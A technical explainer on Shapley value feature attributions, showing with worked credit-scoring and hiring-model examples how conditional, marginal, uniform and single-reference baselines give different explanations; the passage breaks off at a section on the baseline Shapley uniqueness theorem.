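# How the choice of baseline or background data changes Shapley value explanations

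## What a Shapley value is and why it needs a stand-in for missing features

A Shapley value explanation divides a single prediction of a machine learning model among the features the model used. Each feature (such as income, age or the number of late payments) receives a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to work out what taking part in a game is worth to each player. Its best-known version for models is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. To apply the method, someone has to decide what the model would output if some of the features were missing. There are several defensible ways to do this, and they can give different attributions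 for the same prediction.

People often want such explanations because they were rejected on the basis of a model's score. In one Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the firm used them, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Suppose the scoring model used ten features. A Shapley value explanation would give the customer ten numbers showing how much each feature counted, positive for features that raised the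 score and negative for those that lowered it.

### Dividing a payoff among players

In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) describes a cooperative game by a finite set of players and a function v. A coalition S is any group of the players, and v(S) is the amount the group can obtain by itself. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, while machine learning researchers usually call it the value function.

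Suppose two players, A and B, earn 60 and 20 alone and 100 together, so v(A) = 60, v(B) = 20 and v(AB) = 100. Together they earn 20 more than they would separately, and they need a way to divide it. Shapley's rule adds the players one at a time, credits each with the amount they add to the total, and averages these credits over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
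| A, then B | 60 | 40 |
| B, then A | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

A gets 70 and B gets 30. With d players there are d! orders, and many of them put the same people ahead of player i. Grouping those orders together gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all players, S runs over every coalition without i (including the empty one), and |S| is the number of players in S. The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S, the amount by which v rises when i joins. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i can arrive in (d − |S| − 1)! different orders.

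Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applied the rule to a market for gloves, where a matched pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. One player has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. The left glove's owner completes a pair unless she arrives first, so she does so in two-thirds of the orders and her value is 2/3. A right glove's owner completes a pair only by arriving second, directly after the left glove's owner, which happens in one order out of six, so each has a value of 1/6. Under perfect competition the price of the surplus gloves would fall to zero, but Shapley noted that his value still gives their owners some credit for bargaining power.

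### The axioms, and what they take as given

Averaging over orders of arrival may look like one convention among many. The case for it is that no other division satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. Serrano gives four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N), the amount that all the players obtain together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment.
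- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Linearity, which Serrano calls additivity: a player's payment in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's payments in each.

*A value for n-person games* lists only three axioms, because one of them combines efficiency and dummy. Linearity is the hardest to justify as a principle of fairness, and Serrano regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. He also reports that H. P. Young derived the same division in 1985 without assuming linearity. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and required that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same payment in both.

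The example of A and B shows how the axioms force the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the general proof, which breaks a game into simpler games, each worth a fixed amount only when every member of a particular group is present. The game for A and B has three such pieces. The first is worth 60 when A is present; B is a dummy in it, so A gets all 60. The second is worth 20 when B is present, and B gets all 20. The third is worth 20 only when both are present, and since A and B are interchangeable in it, symmetry and efficiency give each of them 10. By linearity, their shares of the three pieces add up to 70 for A and 30 for B.

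This argument takes v as given, and the axioms concern only how to divide the money once the figures 60, 20 and 100 are known. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, strengthened the theorem by showing that the axioms determine the value of a game v even if they are applied only to games built from v's own subgames, but this result also takes v as given. If v(A) is lowered from 60 to 40 and the other figures stay the same, the same four axioms give A 60 and B 40, although the two players still earn 100 together.

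### A trained model is not yet a game

When the players are people, v usually already has a meaning even if some of them are absent. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. The company still makes a profit or a loss on days when an employee stays at home.

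To explain the refused customer's score, we can treat each of the ten features as a player and the score as the payoff. A coalition S is then a set of features treated as known, and v(S) should be the model's output given only those features. But the model is a function f that needs all ten features, so it has no output for a row without an income. As Chen and colleagues put it, machine learning models are not coalitional games by default.

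One solution is to train a new model for every subset of the features, so that there is a model without income. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list earlier work that did this. Chen and colleagues object that the retrained models may be unrelated to the original, and the customer wants to know about the model that produced the refusal. A developer can also train the original model from the start to accept missing values, but this doesn't help with a model already in use.

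What remains is to fill the gaps. The features in S keep the values of the explained input (the customer), and the other features borrow values from elsewhere. The outcome is a composite input, which f can score like any other row. Four sources of borrowed values recur in the literature:

- A reference point: the missing values come from one fixed input, such as a row of zeros or the average applicant, and the resulting attributions go by the name of baseline Shapley.
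- Uniform draws: the missing values come from random draws in which every value in a feature's range is equally likely.
- Draws from the data: the missing values come from the rows of other applicants, whether or not those applicants resemble the customer, which gives marginal Shapley.
- Draws from similar data: the missing values come only from applicants who match the customer on the features in S, which gives conditional Shapley.

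Wherever the borrowed values are random, v(S) is the average score over the draws.

When every feature is known, there is nothing to fill in, so v(N) is the customer's actual score whichever source of borrowed values one uses. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, including the empty one, and all except the full coalition have values that depend on the source as well as on f. The value of the empty coalition is the score the model would give with no information about the customer. Game theorists set this value to zero, but for a model it is the reference prediction, so efficiency means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction. A different source can therefore change this total as well as how it is divided among the features.

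The choice of stand-in can also change which features count as dummies. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish the model f from the value function v and point out that Shapley's axioms hold for v. Suppose the scoring model never uses postcode, but postcode is correlated with income. If the missing values come from similar applicants, adding postcode to the known features changes which applicants count as similar, which changes the average income and the average score. Postcode is therefore not a dummy in v, even though f doesn't use it, so it can receive a nonzero attribution without violating the dummy axiom.

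Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" for model explanation, and they offer a separate uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley. Chen and colleagues say more mildly that every variant satisfies all the axioms for its own game, and that axioms about the game should not be confused with axioms about the model. Their wording seems closer to the truth, because the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given v. But it gives no reason to prefer one v to another, and papers that cite the axioms to support their attributions sometimes treat it as if it did.

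Researchers have not settled on one convention either. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP by drawing missing features conditional on the known ones, then suggested ignoring the dependence between them because the conditional averages were hard to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), which appeared in the same month, reports that the marginal version has become dominant and that the most widely used software follows it. A reader therefore cannot be sure from the term "SHAP value" alone which version was used. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the versions are not interchangeable, since each makes its own assumptions about how the data arose and what the explanation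 is for.

### Choosing a game and approximating its solution

Apart from the choice of v, Shapley values are also hard to compute. The formula needs v for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Twenty features form more than a million coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. Software often samples instead, for example by drawing M orders of arrival at random and averaging a feature's marginal contributions over them. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is proportional to 1/M, so four times as many orders halve the typical error.

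Chen and colleagues' survey sorts 24 algorithms by how each one removes features and how it copes with the number of coalitions. To compare sampling methods on the same game, they used baseline Shapley with one explained input and one reference point, on tree-based models whose structure allows an exact answer. They then measured how far each method's estimates were from that answer as the number of samples grew. KernelSHAP samples coalitions and fits a weighted regression to their values, and a variant that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, the leading methods were ones that give more samples to the features with the most variable contributions, which probably explains their lead. These errors are defined only for a chosen reference point, because without one there is no exact answer to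 measure them against.

Two runs of the software may give the refused customer different Shapley values for income. If the runs differ only in their random seed, more samples will bring the values together. If they use different reference points, more samples will bring each value closer to the exact value for its own reference point, but won't remove any gap between those exact values. A standard error computed from the sampling of coalitions covers only the first kind of difference.

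The value function v often has to be estimated too. An average over all applicants is estimated by averaging over a finite background dataset, the set of rows given to the software. An average over similar applicants is harder to estimate, because few or no rows match the customer on several features at once. Analysts usually fit another model to fill that gap, and Chen and colleagues class every conditional method in their survey as biased. Some estimation techniques can work with either kind of average. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) develops a method for pooling data from sites that did not all record the same features. The paper uses the marginal version but notes that the estimation framework would work equally well with the conditional one, because the only requirement is that v can be written as an average over individual observations.

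## A two-feature hiring model with six different explanations

With only two features, we can work out every coalition by hand and see exactly where different sources of borrowed values begin to give different attributions. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a two-feature example in which a moving company scores applicants for a job as a mover. The features are male and good lifter, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

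The ten applicants in this example are five men who lift well, four men who don't, and one woman who doesn't. Merrick and Taly compared two models that output 1 for "hire" and 0 for "no hire". The males-only model gives 1 to every man, while the strict model gives 1 only to men who lift well.

| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Males-only model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
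| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), a man who lifts well. Both models output 1 for him, and the question is how much of that output to attribute to each feature.

Merrick and Taly adapted the example from *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), in which a moving company's hiring system might use an applicant's gender or only the ability to lift heavy weights. Men in the example lift better on average, so both features correlate with the hiring decisions, and the correlations alone can't show whether the system uses gender. The difference matters in law because a company accused of discrimination might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Datta, Sen and Zick break the correlation by replacing one feature at a time with random values. In their illustration, the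 system approves 20% of women. When an analyst randomizes the women's gender, the number approved stays the same, but randomizing their lifting ability gets more women hired. The analyst concludes that lifting ability has more influence on these women's results than gender does.

### Where the missing values come from

The formulas below write the composite input as z(x, r, S), where x is the explained input, r is the reference and S is the set of known features. Here x is (1, 1). If r is the woman (0, 0) and S contains only lifting ability, the composite input is (0, 1), a woman who lifts well. With a single reference point, the value of a coalition is the model's output for that one composite input:

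$$v_r(S) = f\bigl(z(x, r, S)\bigr)$$

This is the value function of baseline Shapley. It doesn't specify r, and two natural choices are the woman (0, 0) and a man who isn't a good lifter, (1, 0).

Marginal Shapley replaces the fixed reference with a random row R from the data distribution D and takes the average:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S))\bigr]$$

In the mover example, that is an average over ten composite inputs, one for each applicant in the pool. KernelSHAP, the sampling method from the previous section, uses this value function as an approximation to the conditional version, with which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP:

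$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(R) \mid R_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The condition after the bar limits the average to rows that match the explained input on S. The approximation assumes the features are independent, but they are not independent in the pool of movers, where five of the nine men lift well and the only woman does not.

The two versions have several names. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, gives "marginal" and "conditional" as the current terms. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Sundararajan and Najmi call the marginal version "random baseline Shapley".

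Another option keeps how common each feature's values are but makes the features independent of one another. The resulting distribution Π(D) is the product of marginals:

$$v_{\text{prod}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \Pi(D)}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S))\bigr], \qquad \Pr_{\Pi(D)}(r) = \prod_i \Pr_D(R_i = r_i)$$

Nine-tenths of the applicants are male, and half of all applicants lift well. The product of marginals therefore assigns probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to men who lift well and the same to men who don't. It assigns 0.05 each to women who lift well and women who don't, although the pool has no women who lift well. Merrick and Taly attribute the value function that uses this distribution to QII (quantitative input influence), which Datta and colleagues proposed.

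Finally, the reference can come from a uniform distribution U, in which all four combinations of the two features have probability 0.25:

$$v_{\text{unif}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim U}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S))\bigr]$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this formula in a method that later papers call IME. They chose the uniform distribution because they didn't want to assume that some feature values matter more than others. Their example was the logical expression "1 OR 1". If we hide one value, the result is still certain to be 1, so methods that remove one feature at a time give both values zero importance. If we hide both, three of the four possible pairs give 1, so the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value raises it to 1, and the Shapley formula splits this increase of 1/4 equally, giving each value 1/8.

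Merrick and Taly subtract the reference prediction from each of these formulas so that the empty coalition has a value of zero. This doesn't change the attributions, because the Shapley formula uses only differences between coalition values.

### The strict model, coalition by coalition

Write M for male and L for good lifter. With two features there are two orders of arrival, and the Shapley formula becomes

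$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(M) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(ML) - v(L)\bigr]$$

for male, and the same with M and L exchanged for good lifter. The value of the full coalition, v(ML), is the model's actual output for the applicant, which is 1.

In the conditional version, we average over all ten applicants when we know nothing about the applicant. The model would hire five of them, so v(∅) is 0.5. If we know only that the applicant is male, nine applicants match and the model would hire five of them, so v(M) is 5/9, or 0.556. If we know only that the applicant is a good lifter, five applicants match. All five are men and the model would hire them all, so v(L) is 1. Male therefore contributes 0.056 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, an average of 0.028. Good lifter contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0.444 if it is added second, an average of 0.472.

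The marginal version keeps all ten applicants and overwrites their values. To get v(L), we make every applicant a good lifter and leave their genders unchanged. The model would then hire the nine men but not the woman, so v(L) is 0.9 rather than 1. To get v(M), we make every applicant male. The only woman isn't a good lifter, so the model still wouldn't hire her, and v(M) stays at 0.5. Male adds 0 when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, for an average of 0.05. Good lifter adds 0.4 when it is first and 0.5 when it is second, for an average of 0.45.

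Switching to the product of marginals changes only v(∅), which falls to 0.45. When one feature is known, only the other is drawn, and its frequencies are the same as before. Under the uniform distribution, the model approves a quarter of the combinations when nothing is known and half when either feature is known.

| Source of missing values | v(∅) | v(M) | v(L) | v(ML) | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter |
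|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Product of marginals | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Reference point (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference point (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Merrick and Taly report the attributions for the four distributions, and those for the two reference points follow from the same formula. The figures are exact apart from rounding. Each pair of attributions adds to 1 minus the v(∅) in its row, as efficiency requires. These totals range from 0.5 to 1.

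Merrick and Taly take the table's third row, which uses the product of marginals, to be QII, and Sundararajan and Najmi also describe QII this way. But when Datta and colleagues define the influence of a set of features, they draw new values for the whole set from its joint distribution, so the replaced values all come from the same row of data. For our applicant, the strict model's average output falls by 0.1 if we redraw only his gender, and by 0.5 if we redraw either his lifting ability alone or both features together. The resulting Shapley values are 0.05 for gender and 0.45 for lifting ability, which are the marginal figures. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe their replacement values as "drawn independently from the priors of the given input", which may explain the other reading. The two readings agree whenever only one feature is redrawn.

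The difference between using the data distribution and using the product of marginals can be larger than it is here. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two binary features that are always equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each having probability 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5 under the data distribution and 0.25 under the product of marginals. The model predicts 1 for the input (1, 1), so the attributions must add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

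The strict model treats its two features identically, and the applicant has a 1 on both, yet the conditional, marginal and product versions all credit good lifter with at least six times as much as male. Merrick and Taly regard this as intuitively at odds with the symmetry axiom. No version breaks the axiom, because it applies to v rather than to the model, and here v(M) and v(L) differ. They differ because nine in ten applicants are male and only half lift well, so a random reference usually shares the applicant's gender but often doesn't share his lifting ability. Even when features are independent, an attribution depends on how common the applicant's own value is.

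I would not call the unequal attributions a defect unless the explanation is meant to describe only the model's rule. The reference point (1, 0) gives the most unequal result in the table, but that result is also the easiest to defend as an answer to a simple question: why did this man get a 1 when another man got a 0?

### A feature that the model never uses

The males-only model has a simpler rule, and lifting ability plays no part in it. The same six calculations give the following attributions.

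| Source of missing values | v(∅) | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Product of marginals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference point (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference point (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the conditional version attributes anything to lifting ability. With nothing known, the average output is 0.9. Knowing that the applicant is male raises it to 1. Knowing that the applicant is a good lifter does too, because every good lifter in the pool is a man. Whichever feature we learn first therefore adds 0.1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.05 when we average over the two orders. Merrick and Taly point out that this could be misleading in a discrimination case, because the two features get equal attributions even though the model decides on gender alone.

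Sundararajan and Najmi constructed a more extreme case. Their model outputs y² and ignores its other feature, x. Nearly all the data lie at (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal shares, and the explained input is a very rare row, (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5 and the prediction is 25, so the two features share a difference of about 22.5. No other row has x = 5, so x identifies the row as well as y does, and conditional Shapley gives each feature about 11.25.

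With any fixed reference, a feature the model never uses gets an attribution of exactly zero. Adding feature i to a coalition S changes the composite input from z(x, r, S) to z(x, r, S ∪ {i}), which differs only in feature i. If the model never uses i, its output is the same for both inputs, so i adds nothing to any coalition. Averaging over references also gives zero, because the attribution is zero for each reference.

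But a zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. With the reference point (1, 0), male gets zero even though it is the only feature the males-only model uses, because the reference is also a man and the model gives both the same output. An auditor would be wrong to take that zero as proof that the model ignores gender.

### A woman who lifts well

The conditional version also has difficulty with the question that Datta and colleagues started from. A third model, the lifters-only model, gives a 1 to anyone who lifts well, male or female. It gives the same outputs as the strict model on the ten applicants in the pool, because the two disagree only about women who lift well and the pool has none. Conditional Shapley averages outputs only over applicants in the pool, so it gives 0.028 and 0.472 for both models, although only the strict model requires applicants to be male.

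Marginal Shapley does give the lifters-only and strict models different attributions. For the lifters-only model, v(∅) and v(M) are 0.5 while v(L) and v(ML) are 1, so male gets 0 and good lifter gets 0.5. For the strict model, they get 0.05 and 0.45. The whole difference comes from one composite input, (0, 1), which arises when we give the woman in the pool the applicant's lifting ability.

Critics of the marginal version object to such inputs. According to *shapr*, the marginal formula evaluates the model at implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance. The objection has some force for a trained model, whose output for (0, 1) would be an extrapolation. It seems weaker for the moving company, because a woman who lifts well is unusual in this pool but possible, and if one applies, the output for (0, 1) decides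 whether she gets the job. Defenders of the conditional version usually want to know what the features reveal about the prediction in the population as it is, and for that purpose her absence from the data matters.

### Marginal Shapley as an average over references

The marginal attributions have a close connection with those for single reference points. Merrick and Taly proved that marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over all the references, each weighted by its probability. The proof needs only the definition and a change in the order of addition. Write P(r) for the probability of reference r. By definition, the marginal value of every coalition is a weighted sum of single-reference values:

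$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \sum_r P(r)\, v_r(S)$$

Write w(S) for the fraction in the Shapley formula. Substituting the sum into the formula gives

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{marg}}) = \sum_S w(S) \sum_r P(r)\bigl[v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr]$$

Since P(r) is the same for every S, we can add over coalitions first and over references afterwards:

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{marg}}) = \sum_r P(r) \sum_S w(S)\bigl[v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr] = \sum_r P(r)\,\phi_i(v_r)$$

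This is the linearity axiom applied to a weighted sum of games. The argument does not depend on P being the data distribution, so it also holds for the product of marginals and the uniform distribution.

To check it on the strict model, we need baseline Shapley values for all four possible references. The values for (0, 0) and (1, 0) are in the table above. If the reference is a woman who lifts well, she differs from the applicant only in gender, so male gets 1 and good lifter gets 0. If the reference is identical to the applicant, both features get 0.

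| Reference | Attributions (male, good lifter) | Weight in the data | Weight in the product of marginals | Uniform weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.075, 0.475) | (0.375, 0.375) |

For the data distribution, the sum is 0.1 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 0) = (0.05, 0.45), as before. The marginal, product and uniform versions combine the same four comparisons and differ only in the weights. The marginal attribution of 0.45 to good lifter is the average of four 1s, one 0.5 and five zeros. Using any single applicant in the pool as the reference would not produce 0.45.

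The conditional version's weights change with the coalition, so it isn't an average of this kind. When nothing is known, the references have the weights in the data column. When the applicant's gender is known, the woman has zero weight, and the two groups of men have weights of 4/9 and 5/9. When his lifting ability is known, (1, 1) has all the weight. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires P(r) to be the same for every S.

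A weighted average of the single-reference attributions can match the conditional attributions for some models but not for all. For the strict model, weights of 1/18 on (0, 0), 8/18 on (1, 0) and 9/18 on (1, 1) give the conditional values, 0.028 and 0.472. No weights work for the males-only model, because its unused lifting feature gets zero under every reference, and so under every weighted average, while the conditional version gives it 0.05.

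The conflict disappears if the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that conditional and marginal Shapley then coincide, because knowing some features doesn't change the distribution of the others. They also showed that conditional Shapley can come arbitrarily close to baseline Shapley if it uses an artificial distribution with independent features, each of which almost always has the reference point's value and otherwise has the explained input's.

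### What the applicant would learn

Merrick and Taly suggest reading attributions as contrastive explanations, which explain an outcome by comparing it with another outcome that someone might have expected. Datta and colleagues had already allowed for a simple form of this, in which they replace person A's values with person B's to find which features mattered for A's result as opposed to B's.

Suppose the man who lifts well asks why the strict model gave him a 1. If he is comparing himself with a colleague who isn't a good lifter, the reference point is (1, 0) and lifting ability gets all the credit. If he is comparing himself with the woman in the pool, the reference point is (0, 0) and the two features share the credit equally, because she would still have received a 0 if only one of them had changed.

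The marginal attributions compare him with each applicant in the pool. Half of the applicants are just like him and add nothing to either feature's attribution, and four of the others differ from him only in lifting ability. The 0.05 for male comes entirely from the comparison with the one woman. The model would not have hired him if he had been a woman, even though this attribution is small.

The product of marginals compares him with an imaginary pool that has the same proportions of men and good lifters as the real one, but in which one applicant in twenty is a woman who lifts well. His only advantage over her is being male, so male gets slightly more credit than in the real pool. The uniform distribution makes such women as common as any other group. Its equal attributions of 0.375 reflect the model's rule, which requires both features, but he can learn little from them about how he compares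 with the people who actually applied.

The conditional attributions measure how learning about the applicant changes his expected chance of being hired. Someone who knows the pool and the model, but nothing about this applicant, would give him a 50% chance. Learning that he is male would raise this to 56%. Learning instead that he is a good lifter would raise it to 100%, because in this pool that also reveals that he is a man.

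## A single reference point in linear and nonlinear models

In a linear model, an attribution computed from a single reference point depends on only three numbers: the feature's weight, its value in the explained input and its value in the reference. Write the model as

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where b is a constant and w_i is the weight on feature i. When feature i joins a coalition S, its entry in the composite input changes from r_i to x_i and nothing else changes. The output therefore changes by w_i(x_i − r_i), whichever features S already contains. The Shapley formula averages this same number over all coalitions, so

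$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

Suppose a credit model adds 2 points for every €1,000 of annual income, and the applicant earns €30,000. Income's attribution is 20 points against a reference of €20,000, 10 against €25,000, and −20 against €40,000. Each €1,000 added to the reference income lowers this attribution by 2 points and leaves those of the other features unchanged.

Analysts sometimes leave out the reference and report w_i x_i as the contribution of feature i. Chen and colleagues point out that this implicitly uses zero as the reference. For the applicant, it would give 60 points, the gap between her and someone with no income.

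For a linear model, averaging w_i(x_i − R_i) over many references gives w_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the mean of feature i over those references. Marginal Shapley is therefore the same as baseline Shapley with the mean row as the reference point. The product of marginals has the same feature means, so it gives the same attributions. The uniform version only replaces each mean with the midpoint of the feature's range. Conditional Shapley can differ from the formula when features are correlated, since it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose weight is zero.

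### What zero means

The meaning of zero is often arbitrary, so an all-zero reference can be less neutral than it looks. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses height in inches, weight in pounds and gender. They explain the model's prediction for a man. With the all-zero reference, gender gets an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the man, the model and the prediction are the same.

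In the linear formula, the weight on gender is −10 when men are coded as 1. Coding women as 1 instead changes the weight to +10 and lowers the constant b by 10, so every prediction stays the same.

| Coding | Weight on gender | The man's value | Attribution, zero reference | Attribution, mean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 1, women 0 | −10 | 1 | −10 | −5 |
| Men 0, women 1 | +10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

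The zero in the gender column stands for a woman under the first coding and a man under the second. The man loses 10 points for his gender when compared with a woman and none when compared with another man. Both attributions are correct, but someone told only that the reference is all zeros can't tell which comparison the analyst made.

A mean reference removes this ambiguity. In Chen and colleagues' example, half of the people are men, so the mean is 0.5 under either coding and gender gets −5 both times. The man's height and weight are average, so they get zero. Chen and colleagues consider the mean a reasonable choice for linear models. The mean still depends on the dataset. If 80% of the people were men, the same man's gender would get −2.

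In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) used an even simpler model, the sum of four features, to show how much the choice of background data can change the results. The explained input is (1, 2, 3, 4), so the prediction is 10. They first used a background of one all-zero row, then one of 100 rows drawn randomly between 0 and 10. The last column below gives the exact result for uniform draws, which follows from the linear formula with a mean of 5.

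| | All-zero row | 100 random rows | Exact uniform result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prediction | 0 | 20.36 | 20 |
| Feature with value 1 | 1 | −3.85 | −4 |
| Feature with value 2 | 2 | −3.23 | −3 |
| Feature with value 3 | 3 | −2.34 | −2 |
| Feature with value 4 | 4 | −0.93 | −1 |

Each column adds up to 10, apart from rounding, but every attribution changes sign between the first column and the second. The feature with the largest attribution in the first column has the smallest absolute attribution in the second.

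Geada and colleagues find the second set of attributions less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works. They concede that choosing the zeros "relies on intimate knowledge of the model's inner workings", which an analyst with a real model would not have. The analyst would also have to know how the features are coded. Suppose the dataset recorded each feature as its distance below 10, so the same input became (9, 8, 7, 6) and the model became 40 minus the sum. A row of zeros would then represent four 10s in the original coding, and the attributions would be −9, −8, −7 and −6.

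The reader of an explanation also needs to know the reference. Geada and colleagues describe a made-up loan decision in which the applicant's number of children adds 22 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. Without the reference, the applicant can't tell whether the increase came from having more children than the comparison cases or from having fewer.

### When the model is not linear

In a nonlinear model, changing one feature's reference value can change the attributions of the other features. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function f = (x₁ + x₂)³ to compare two attribution methods, and it is also useful for comparing references. For the explained input (5, 1), the prediction is 6³ = 216.

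With (0, 0) as the reference, the model outputs 0 when neither feature is known, 125 when only x₁ is known and 1 when only x₂ is known. So x₁ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, for an average of 170. Similarly, x₂ adds 1 or 91, for an average of 46. If only the reference value of x₂ changes, from 0 to 1, that value matches the explained input, so x₂ gets an attribution of 0 and x₁ gets the whole difference in output, 215. The attribution of x₁ rises by 45 even though its own reference value is unchanged.

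For a nonlinear model, using the mean row as the baseline also doesn't always give the marginal Shapley values. A linear model's prediction at the mean input equals its mean prediction, but Chen and colleagues note that this is not true in general. Suppose the model cubes the sum of two features, and the data consist of two rows, (0, 0) and (2, 2). The prediction at their mean, (1, 1), is 8, but the mean of the two predictions, 0 and 64, is 32.

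| Reference | Reference prediction | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 170 | 46 |
| (2, 2) | 64 | 234 | −82 |
| Both rows, averaged (marginal Shapley) | 32 | 202 | −18 |
| Mean row (1, 1) | 8 | 208 | 0 |

The mean row therefore explains a gap of 208, while marginal Shapley explains a gap of 184. The value of x₂ equals its mean, so its attribution is zero with the mean row as the baseline. With marginal Shapley, its attribution is −18 because the loss from having 1 rather than 2 outweighs the gain from having 1 rather than 0.

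Chen and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in images, where a pixel that matches the reference can get no credit and a mean reference makes regions that resemble the mean look less important.

Averaging also produces values that no one in the data has. A value halfway between male and female is harmless in a linear model, but nonlinear models that agree on every real input can treat it differently. For example, the mean applicant in the pool for the previous section's strict hiring model is 0.9 male and 0.5 good lifter. Below are three ways to program that model's rule, with the attributions each gives for the man who lifts well. All three give the same answer for every real applicant.

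| How the program applies the rule | Output for the mean applicant | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two features | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Requires both features to equal 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Requires both features to exceed 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Decision trees usually split features at thresholds like those in the third row. An auditor who tested the three programs on every possible real applicant, including women who lift well, would find no difference between them. The differences in the table come entirely from running the programs on inputs that describe people as partly male or partly good at lifting.

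### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley covers methods that take a model, an explained input and a reference point and return one attribution per feature. Four of its six axioms are the familiar efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry, restated for the model f rather than for the value function v. Linearity now concerns weighted sums of models, and symmetry covers two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the reference. The other two axioms are new:

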